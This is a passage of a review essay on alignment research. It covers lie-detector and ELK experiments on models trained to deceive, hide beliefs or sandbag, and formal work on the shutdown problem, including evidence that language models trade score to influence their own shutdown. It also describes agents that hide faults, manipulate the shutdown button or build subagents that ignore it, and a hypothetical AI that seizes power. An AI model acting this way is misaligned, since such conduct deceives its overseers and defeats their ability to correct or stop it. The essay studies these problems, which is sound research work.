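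The methods had to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, given a collection that was 99% or 100% safe. Only the probe trained on easy questions exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a large model because it never used the unbalanced collection, but it reached only 0.67 with a smaller model.

When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions, which aren't matters of fact, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. The ELK report excludes contestable questions by definition, but a developer with a large unlabelled collection may not know which questions to exclude.

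Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes, and combining labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones. Both helped in some tests, but not reliably. The team tested a method that needs fewer resources in place of the 2025 method. Earlier work had found that the two produce labels of similar accuracy, but the 2025 method, which had given good results, might still do better in these tests.

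### Does the model believe otherwise?

All these tests rely on the model knowing the right answer. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or conceal information, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model that has learned to say the sky is green might believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a lie detector that finds no lie is correct. One of the models, from Cywiński and colleagues, was meant to know that its user was female. It passed its makers' test, but in new situations it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

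The three researchers, all at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 models whose beliefs are easier to verify. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers discarded any example in which the reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one model reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine form "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer and then denies knowing. The two pairs of models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% and 78% of unfamiliar situations where it was relevant. The models that deliberately did badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so in 94% of new problems.

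Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. Two were probes on activations, one used the model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions, and the fourth was another AI model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it classifies as honest, so random guessing would score 0.5.

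| Detector | Lies the researchers asked for in a prompt | Lies the model learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Established activation probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| New probe, trained on the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The AI judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but this score overstates its ability. The judge could read the written reasoning, and the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the model's belief.

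Cooney and colleagues describe a form of circularity in building these tests. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can detect in some other way. A model that hid its knowledge perfectly could never become a verified test case. The ELK problem includes such models, so a method that fails only on them does not solve it.

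Labels are also uncertain when researchers tempt models to lie instead of training them to. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 situations that tempt models to contradict themselves. About a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them. In one situation, a model picks a wrong answer because someone has marked it with a star, then gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. The stated reason looks like a lie, but the model may have no access to why it chose the answer.

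Training a detector on half of the types of lie raised its AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. It reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the untrained model. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors probably learned what each situation looked like on the surface. Adding more types of lie to the training did not help.

In the newest tests, researchers try to make the concealment itself more demanding. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a fair test needs a model that still has the knowledge, withholds an answer only where its overseer would also fail, and does not give that answer up easily.

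### What a good score would show

The experiments preserve the three parts of the original statement to different degrees:

| Task | Does the model know? | What replaces the person who cannot check? | Is the answer clear-cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Probably, since the questions are easy | A method that gets no labels | Yes |
| Measurement tampering | Uncertain | Labels only where the measurements are accurate | Yes |
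| Quirky models | Yes, from training as Alice | Labels only for Alice's easy questions | Yes |
| Secret-keepers | Mostly, though one did poorly in a later check | A smaller AI model | Yes |
| Censored models | At least sometimes | Nothing: people can look up the answers | Mostly |
| Unsupervised stress tests | Usually | Hard questions without labels | Not for political opinions |
| Belief-verified liars | Probably, judging by the written reasoning | A detector that, except for the AI judge, cannot see the reasoning | Yes |

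The second part is the hardest to preserve. A test can show that a reporter does better than copying one particular weak judge, as the best probes did with Bob. But the correct answers in these tests all make sense in human terms, so a reporter that reasoned as well as possible within the human picture of the world would pass them all. The breaker won the second round with this same bad reporter. Even tasks where models are much better than people don't rule out such a reporter if people could understand the answer once somebody explained it.

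The SmartVault's predictor might use concepts that people lack, but none of the tests involves a model that does. Language models learn largely from human writing, so their concepts of a film review or a user's gender are probably close to ours.

Failure can be more informative than success in these experiments, because a method that mistakes Alice's opinion for the truth has failed on an easier problem than ELK, and there is little reason to trust it with the harder one. This holds only if the model knew the answer, which is why the work on verifying beliefs matters. The experiments also provide evidence about how often training produces each kind of reporter, which the worst-case standard leaves out. In quirky models, simple probes usually found the truth, which would encourage a developer who cared about likely outcomes, though ARC's breaker would not accept it as an answer.

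Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful tool among many for auditing models, and the strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach with current methods. The SmartVault's owners need something close to the strong hope, because they must decide whether to approve a plan based on one answer. If their method is unreliable, they may not find out in time. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has correct labels, a method's failure can go unnoticed until it is catastrophic.

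## What does a fully formal statement add? The shutdown problem

ELK has no formal definition of knowledge, so people must judge whether a proposal has failed. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that lets people switch it off and doesn't try to cause or prevent its own shutdown. Researchers have stated this problem in terms of probabilities and utility functions (rules that give each outcome a number for how good it is), so readers can check much of a proposed solution with algebra.

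Making a simple program stop when somebody presses a button is easy, but it is harder to stop an agent that is capable enough to disable the button, talk people out of pressing it, or build a second agent that has no button. Almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to do these things, because it can achieve more while it is running.

### Five conditions

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They study shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction, but stress that they don't expect anyone to attach literal buttons to real agents.

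Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action a, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes a second action. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

1. If somebody presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
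2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the pressing.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse, where normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4. The programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button, so the expected value of not interfering is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Hiding a fault takes 1 unit of work but reduces the chance to 10%, so its expected value is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. The agent therefore hides the fault.

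Making shutdown worth 20 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone is now worth 15, but spending 1 unit to frighten the programmers into pressing it with 90% probability is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9.

### Utility indifference and its correction term

Soares and colleagues examine a variation on a technique by Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors, which makes the two outcomes equally valuable whatever the agent does first:

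U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E[U_N | no press; a] is the expected value of normal work after action a, given that nobody presses the button. The correction f adds this value and subtracts what the agent expects to get from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | no press; a], no matter how likely a press is.

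In the warehouse, with shutdown worth 4 again, leaving the button alone gives f = 10 − 4 = 6, so both outcomes are worth 10. Hiding the fault gives f = 9 − 4 = 5, so both are worth 9. The agent therefore leaves the button alone. It also shuts down after a press, because its second action can't change f and it can gain only by doing what U_S rewards.

But the proposal completely fails the fourth condition. Suppose the agent has to write software for the warehouse's forklifts. Making them obey the button takes extra time and reduces the value of normal work from 10 to 9. If they keep driving after a press, U_S is −1,000.

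| | Forklifts obey the button | Forklifts ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 9 | 10 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 4 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 9 − 4 = 5 | 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 |
| U if somebody presses | 4 + 5 = 9 | −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 |
| Expected utility | 9 | 10 |

The agent builds forklifts that ignore the button because the correction cancels the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that it would build them no matter how little time this saved or how large the penalty was.

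Their proof also shows a conflict between the conditions. If "otherwise maximises U_N" means acting exactly like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the button, the agent can't use any resources to make the forklifts obey. Some weaker reading must be right, but Soares and colleagues don't know how many resources the agent should devote to this. They reject "whatever it takes" because the agent might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

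The second and third conditions fail less obviously, because Soares and colleagues proved that the agent would never accept a lower value of E[U_N | no press; a] to change the chance of a press. But the agent may still manipulate the button when doing so raises that value. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching it is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and E[U_N | no press; a] rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition. The second fails in the reverse case, where the agent removes an arm that would press the button after heads.

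The theorem was correct, but it covered only manipulation that makes normal work worse. Soares and colleagues had warned that their formula for manipulation was incomplete. Their model is formal, but the five conditions are in ordinary language, and "manipulate" is almost as hard to define as "know" is in ELK. They think a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, and they expect the subagent problem to be harder.

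### The AI Alignment Awards

The 2015 paper later became the basis of a contest. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems, shutdown and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained by reward keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $75,000 grant over 18 months to support the shutdown contest.

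The organisers received 118 entries and awarded seven final prizes, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023).

| Contest | Winner | Prize | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Two theorems about the difficulty of the problem, and a proposed solution |
| Shutdown | Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | A proof that two attractive conditions conflict |
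| Shutdown | Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | $6,000 | Tests of language models, written by language models |
| Shutdown | Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | A way to make shutdown valuable to an agent, as a chance to correct its beliefs |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | A mathematical framework for how training instils a goal that only correlates with the intended one |
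| Goal misgeneralisation | Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | A method of explaining an agent through a series of simpler circuits |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | A theory of how people's values depend on one another, for predicting their preferences |

These prizes add up to $61,000. The organisers also gave honourable mentions of $1,000 each. They reported five mentions but listed six recipients, one of them anonymous, so the total was $66,000 or $67,000.

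The entries went through two rounds of judging, and the published comments on the winners are by Nate Soares, John Wentworth and Richard Ngo. No entry solved either problem. The organisers had said beforehand that neither problem was specified well enough for precise or quantitative grading, and the judges did not simply mark the shutdown entries against the five conditions. Wentworth praised Ruthenis's understanding of the problem but called the proposal not particularly promising. Perez and colleagues won with an experimental paper that found, among other things, that a common training method made models express more desire to avoid being shut down. Soares, who was judging work on a problem from his own paper, praised Thornley for splitting the problem into finer assumptions and asking which ones a designer could weaken.

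The two largest shutdown prizes therefore went to entries that made the difficulty more precise, though Thornley also proposed a solution. Snyder's result is the easier one to check. Its proof uses a choice among four actions, such as these:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
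| C | 10% | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Snyder's "sane pure bets" condition requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected utility when two actions have the same chance of shutdown. It must therefore prefer A to B, and C to D. The "weak indifference" condition requires it to prefer an action that turns out better both if it shuts down and if it doesn't, so that it never gains by changing the chance of shutdown. It must therefore prefer B to C, and D to A. Together, the two conditions make its preferences circular, running from A to B to C to D and back to A.

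Any solution therefore has to give up at least one of the two conditions or accept circular preferences. Utility indifference gives up sane pure bets: the agent considers only what happens if nobody presses the button, so it chooses B over A. Soares expected the result to help people analyse other proposals by asking which condition each one gives up and why.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the first half of the winning entry into a paper for decision theorists, *The shutdown problem* (2024). The paper reduces the five conditions to three, dropping the one about subagents. The agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 theorems, which were about agents that maximise expected utility.

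In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing, or try to cause it. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it prefers.
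- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will therefore reliably try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed.

The Second Theorem shows that useful agents will usually have such a preference. It keeps the first two assumptions and adds completeness, meaning the agent can compare any two options. If it doesn't prefer either, they are tied, and any improvement to one breaks the tie. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be tied on at most six of these pairs, so in at least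 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes make sacrifices to prevent or cause a shutdown, and that the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice. This undermines the hope that tampering would require too great a sacrifice to be worthwhile. For example, a useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down after finding 50 facts and running for another day in which it finds none. Then it will give up the 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101 tomorrow.

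Developers who want to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone must make it violate at least one of these assumptions, so the list is also a guide to possible solutions. For each one, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether this would help. They could train an agent to dislike tampering, for example, but it might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that appeared in training. In 2024, Thornley found no assumption for which both answers were clearly yes, but was exploring violations of completeness.

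### Incomplete preferences

People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between teaching in Lisbon and nursing in Oslo, and still have none if the Oslo job paid ten euros more a month. Yet they would prefer the Oslo job with the extra ten euros to the same job without it.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent would choose at random between a guaranteed short life and a guaranteed long one, however good or bad either was. Real decisions usually change only how likely each length is. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent is then neutral, meaning it never gives anything up to make one length of life more likely than another.

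Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running for only one step | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each of the two possible lengths of life, finds that allowing shutdown is better in both cases, and allows it. This is attractive because it works even though the developers failed to give the agent a good goal.

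Neutrality closely resembles Snyder's weak indifference, so it too must conflict with sane pure bets. If the agent ignores how likely each length of life is, it can't choose both A over B and C over D, although A and C are the better bets.

A common objection is that someone could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades, which might give the agent a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. The theorem also doesn't cover some cases. A neutral agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site was convenient. It might also create subagents that resist shutdown. Thornley thinks these would usually be copies with the same neutrality, but someone replying under a later post about the proposal concedes that the preference structure alone guarantees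 nothing about subagents. The condition missing from the 2024 list is therefore still a problem.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences and treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person.

The proposal can be tested. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid and gave them less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time. The agents learned to vary how long they ran while still collecting coins effectively.

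Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to four language models. In one test, a model could raise its expected score by accepting a lower score at every possible shutdown time in exchange for making a later shutdown more likely. A neutral model would always refuse. One model accepted in 87% of its answers after ordinary training and 68% after the new training, while another accepted in 98% and 93%. In October 2026, the researchers reran their language-model experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly driven some earlier results. The new training moves models toward neutrality, but all four still accepted lower scores to influence their shutdown in about two thirds of answers or more.

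### Disagreement about the conditions

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts Thornley's proofs but doubts that they show a danger of catastrophe. Thorstad objects most to the assumption that an agent doesn't care about tampering in itself. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to defying them when they have just asked it to shut down. Even an indifferent agent can treat the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Thornley's argument that perfect obedience is hard to train doesn't show that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

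An older result weakens the point about evidence. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied agents that learn what people value and so have a reason to follow shutdown instructions, and showed that a programmer's error in the agent's model of reward can remove that reason. This matters because people may want to shut an agent down when its programmers have made such an error.

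Thorstad also argues that neutrality makes agents less useful. On the grid, an agent can press a button to prolong the game and collect more coins. A fully neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins it could gain. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss because it compares the agent's result only with the best possible result for the game length the agent chose. They acknowledge this and plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense.

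Some disagreements are about what to require of an agent. Soares and colleagues forbid an agent to cause its own shutdown because it might do harm to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building agents that want to shut down, so that an agent that escaped human control would switch itself off. They think the risk of manipulation is not so serious. Thorstad also drops the prohibition, since it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

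In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) go further and count an agent as solving a shutdown problem if the expected result for people is not negative. In a comment on Akash's announcement of the contest winners, Carey wrote that corrigibility is not quite what a safety guarantee requires, and proposed a different set of conditions, starting with obedience to shutdown instructions.

Formality has made it easier to see what these disputes are about. Thorstad can name the assumption to reject, and anyone can recalculate the forklift example without asking Soares whether it counts. Entrants in the ELK contest, by contrast, depended on ARC's rulings. But calculations within the model can't settle which conditions to use. An agent that seeks its own shutdown fails the 2015 conditions, yet it might still be safer than one that meets them.

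## Is the precise problem still the original problem?

Algebra can show whether a proposal meets a set of conditions, but judging whether meeting them would make anyone safer requires comparing the problem statement with the worry behind it. Critics who make this comparison tend to object either that a solution would leave the worry in place or that the statement captures only part of the question and draws effort away from the rest.

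Suppose a town that floods every spring asks an engineer how high its river wall should be. If the water actually comes up through the drains, the question is unfaithful to the town's problem, because no wall will reduce the flooding. If the river causes half the floods, a better wall will help, but the council may then spend its whole budget on the wall and leave nothing for the drains. The question has then narrowed the council's work. People can find out whether the question is unfaithful by studying it and the floods, but to find out whether it has narrowed the work, they also have to look at the budget.

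An unfaithful problem statement needs rewriting, but a narrow one may be fine as it is if other people work on the parts of the original problem it leaves out.

### Carnap, Strawson and changing the subject

Philosophers had a similar argument in the middle of the twentieth century. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described "explication", the replacement of a vague everyday concept by an exact one. People once used "fish" for more or less any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because it let them say much more about the animals that remained. Carnap set four conditions for a good replacement:

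- *Similarity.* The new concept applies in most of the cases where people used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
- *Exactness.* Explicit rules say how to use it.
- *Fruitfulness.* It helps people to state many general laws or theorems.
- *Simplicity.* It is as simple as the other three conditions permit.

In a 1963 collection of essays on Carnap, P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one changes the subject, because the substitute doesn't help people understand the concept that puzzled them. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied in the same volume that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for many jobs but too crude for some. He added that nobody accuses a biologist who slices tissue with a precision instrument of evading the question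 of how to use a pocketknife.

In ELK, the vague concept is an AI system that hides things from people. The exact replacement is a model that gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The two are similar enough in central cases, such as a reporter that calls a stolen diamond safe, but the replacement leaves out cases where the model stays silent and anything people lack the concepts to ask about. It is only partly exact, because nobody has defined "know". It has been fruitful, leading to the argument that perfect labels are not enough and later to theorems and experiments. It does less well on simplicity, given the seven features of knowledge.

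Strawson's objection also applies in alignment, though with less force than in philosophy. An owner who says the SmartVault is hiding things may mean that people can't trust a machine whose plans they can't follow. A truthful answer about the diamond doesn't restore that trust. But most people who worry about AI systems hiding things want to avoid a disaster, and they can give up the everyday meaning of "hide" if the replacement helps them do that.

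Carnap's similarity condition is too weak for alignment, because a formulation can agree with the original worry in nearly every case and still fail in the case that matters. A definition of "fish" that gets a few animals wrong does little harm. But the SmartVault searches for the plans that look best, so if an exact concept of hiding misses one kind of theft in a hundred, the search may well find that kind.

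### Four checks

One way to test a formulation is to check whether a case where a proposal fails can be traced back to the outcome people fear. Christiano and colleagues say that every counterexample to ELK leads back to a situation in which a powerful AI system deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity. In one of their examples, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and people cannot tell whether it will make tiny drones to kill everyone. A reporter that simulates a human observer would say that the factory makes whatever it appears to make, for the same reason it would say a missing diamond was safe.

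Some wrong answers are less harmful. If an AI system builds a strawberry from scratch, a reporter might be wrong about whether the result is "really" a strawberry, but nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. As with the rebuilt chair, Christiano and colleagues care only about how the object came to be there, because a disaster could go unnoticed if the reporter gets that history wrong. For example, a video of healthy, happy people might show actors, automata or a moving picture held in front of the camera.

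Tracing failures in this way shows that they matter, but it cannot reveal dangers that never appear as failures of the stated problem. To find those, one can suppose the problem is solved and ask what could still go wrong.

Christiano and colleagues do this with an imaginary AI system called Cakey, which learns by baking cakes and receiving a score from 1 to 10 for each. Cakey becomes so intelligent that it seizes power and forces people to give it tens forever. To avoid this, the developers would try to get Cakey's knowledge without training Cakey:

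1. They search for instructions that would let people, with AI help, bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. The best instructions may be opaque, such as an order to run a certain physics simulation. The developers use a solution to ELK to connect whatever is in the simulation to things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.
3. People use those answers to score possible futures, favouring ones that keep humans safe and leave their options open.
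4. The developers train a new AI system on the scores.

ELK is only the second step of the plan, though Christiano and colleagues believe it contains much of the difficulty. They admit the plan could fail even if developers carried it out perfectly, because the new system might behave well in training and catastrophically after release. They hope a solution to ELK would help here too, since both problems require a way to favour an honest system over a dishonest one that does equally well in training. They also worry that people's values could slowly change for the worse without anything looking wrong. A solution to ELK would thus remove one danger and leave others, so ELK is narrower than the original problem but still faithful to it.

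It also helps to look for a cheating solution, one that meets the exact conditions but misses their purpose. The ELK report gives an example. The direct translator is specific to one predictor and would produce gibberish if attached to another. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with many predictors. The builder therefore proposes penalising reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker responds with a human simulator that first checks which predictor it is attached to and outputs nonsense unless that is the expected predictor. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty as well as any reporter could, but it is no more honest than the original human simulator.

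The same search is useful for whole problem statements. An agent that never did anything would pass most of the shutdown conditions, so the requirement to do ordinary work is essential. In ELK, a trivial reporter might attribute everything to chance, but it would fail wherever the model has a better explanation that people would understand.

The last check is to ask the people who hold the original worry whether a solution would relieve it. Christiano and colleagues report that they have spoken to nobody who expects ELK to be a real problem in practice but is content never to fix it. The optimists they describe think either that honest reporting will be easy, or that people can manage with weaker, more checkable AI systems until those systems help them find something better. This is evidence that ELK is worth solving, but it doesn't show that a solution would be enough. The answer also depends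 on whom one asks, because people who say they worry about misaligned AI may fear different things.

### Does ELK miss the hard part?

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares worries most about what MIRI researchers call the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI system's abilities start to work in many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training does not carry over. The usual comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but once people became clever enough, they invented birth control. Soares asks whether each research plan would deal with this problem if it achieved its own goals.

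Soares thinks ELK does not pass. Soares imagines developers who train a reporter alongside an increasingly capable AI system, use it to notice when the system starts to consider deception, and then train the deception away. Soares expects this to go wrong in several ways.

An AI system's new abilities may not come from gradient descent. Much of what people can do comes from their culture and textbooks, and hardly any of it from recent changes in their genes. If an AI system improves similarly, developers may not be able to correct it quickly through training.

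The AI's concepts may also change too fast for the reporter. Soares compares the developers to someone who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and has learned to decode what they see. When one species invents language and abstract mathematics, the scanner is of little use for understanding its thoughts about topology. A reporter that keeps up must itself be extremely capable, and the developers have to keep it honest through the same transition. Soares concludes that the plan mostly assumes the hard problem away.

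Besides this charge of unfaithfulness, Soares accuses the field as a whole of narrowing the problem. Measured by hours worked, most alignment research seems to Soares to address something other than the hard problem, as if pandemic experts had spent nearly all their effort on getting people to eat more healthily. Soares is glad that some people are looking for ways around the hard problem and objects only to how few are working on it directly. Given the state of the field in 2022, Soares predicted "death by problem not assailed". Two hundred people making a hundred fairly independent attempts at the hard problem would be encouraging, even if Soares doubted every attempt.

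Soares warns that the plans in the post are imagined versions which their supporters might not recognise, and says that most of those supporters did not see the post before publication. His version of the ELK plan came from a conversation with another researcher because Christiano was on holiday. In the comments, a member of the ELK project called the description inaccurate. The project doesn't rely on asking an AI system whether it is being deceptive, since the system might not know. Its members wanted ELK to help judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, which is a different part of the problem from the sharp left turn, and they did not expect ELK to solve the latter.

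Christiano replied that the objection was too vague to use. ARC already asks whether a proposed solution would still work for AI systems that gain abilities outside training, for example by reasoning through longer chains of logic or by continuing to learn from trial and error after release. Christiano wanted Soares to describe what such a system might be computing when the reporter stopped working. Without that, it was hard to tell whether Soares had found a new difficulty or had only restated that ELK is difficult.

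This is a good answer to the point about strange concepts. The breaker wins the later rounds by using a predictor whose concepts no longer match human ones, so a worst-case solution would have to handle such a predictor. It is a weaker answer to the point about abilities from outside gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor might do its own learning internally, but they leave such cases to an appendix and describe only a rough hope for handling them. Someone whose main fear is the sharp left turn could therefore reasonably say that the 2021 work on ELK was about a different danger.

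### Is a perfect judge necessary?

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner makes nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers have set themselves a harder problem than they need to. Turner criticises a two-step approach to alignment in which developers first construct a rule that scores plans according to what people want, then build an AI system that cares only about getting a high score.

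Suppose the developers want diamonds and the judge estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The AI system's goal is then a high estimate, not diamonds. If some bizarre plan would fool the judge into giving an enormous estimate, the system will look for it. The judge therefore has to be right about every plan the system can come up with. Turner is 95% confident that any such judge will have exploitable mistakes, because there are so many possible plans and the system searching them would be superintelligent.

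Researchers have not managed to write a safe scoring rule even for simple tasks, such as making diamonds or putting one strawberry on a plate. Many people take this as a sign that alignment is hard, but Turner sees it as evidence of a bad framing, since the complexity of human values can't explain why the strawberry task is hard too.

Turner compares training to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws. People also don't simply pursue whatever activates their brains' reward circuits. A soldier who dives onto a grenade to save friends is acting on values that past rewards helped to form. Turner thinks human values always arise in this indirect way and guesses that this is about one bit of evidence against the two-step framing, enough to double the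 odds against it.

Turner also resists the worst-case standard. If developers reward an AI system whenever it makes them smile, a breaker will point out that the system could force people to smile. Turner replies that this scheme is certain to fail only if no likely course of training would lead the system to care about people, and that nobody has shown this. ARC's builder has to rule out every coherent story of failure, whereas Turner asks the pessimist to show that success is unlikely.

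Turner's essay is mainly about other topics, but its argument applies to ELK's SmartVault, which chooses the plan whose predicted video looks best. The owners need an extremely reliable reporter because the vault's search will exploit any weakness in their judgement. A vault that cared about the diamond would have no reason to fool them. If Turner is right, ELK could be faithful to the original problem, in that solving it would relieve the worry, and still be a poor choice, because it is harder than the original and would narrow the range of solutions people consider.

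Turner's essay doesn't remove Christiano and colleagues' fear that somebody will build systems like the SmartVault anyway if they prove very effective. Turner also deliberately doesn't propose a method for making an AI system care about diamonds.

A commenter on Turner's related posts also pointed out that a perfect judge may be unrealistic, but so is an AI system with exactly the right values, and one with slightly wrong values might compete with people for resources. The useful comparison is between an imperfect judge and imperfect values. Turner doubts that values have to be perfect, and expects a system with several values to make room for people if it cares about them enough. Developers would still need to find out whether it did. Reading a system's values from its internal workings is probably no easier than getting it to report where a diamond is.

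### Working where the light is good

Christiano recommended finding the hardest difficulties that one can describe concretely and working on those. In the discussion under Soares's post, John Wentworth replied that this advice assumes that finding a faithful concrete description isn't itself the hard part. If it is, people may solve one clear problem after another and approach the unclear one very slowly, or never reach it.

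Wentworth would start from the feeling that many different plans are getting stuck in a similar place, then try to work out what those failures have in common and state it precisely. In this view, studying one failure of one plan is likely to produce a definition too narrow to help with any other plan. Once researchers have a reasonable sense of where the common obstacle lies, Wentworth would also have them ignore most plans that don't address it, even before anyone has formalised it. Wentworth thought Christiano was throwing away useful evidence, like someone who insists that nobody knows anything about an updated COVID vaccine until a large trial has finished.

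Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of a difficulty and explain why particular approaches fail because of it, not being "formal". A deep problem ought to show up in particular cases, and physicists and computer scientists often make progress by studying the simplest case that confuses them. Christiano imagined a cryptographer trying to stop attackers from secretly intercepting and altering messages. A sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard in general, which is true but gives the cryptographer nothing to work on.

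Christiano conceded that ARC's approach would be in trouble if there were a good argument that its plans would fail, but nobody could turn it into a concrete story of failure. He did not know of such an argument and was keen to hear one.

The two methods are more alike than this exchange suggests, and ELK is a fair example of what Wentworth recommends. Christiano and colleagues found the same obstacle in several quite different proposals, then named it and stated it precisely. The streetlight objection applies more strongly to some of the later experiments, which need questions with known answers and so leave out the situation that made ELK difficult.

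### When narrowing is a gain

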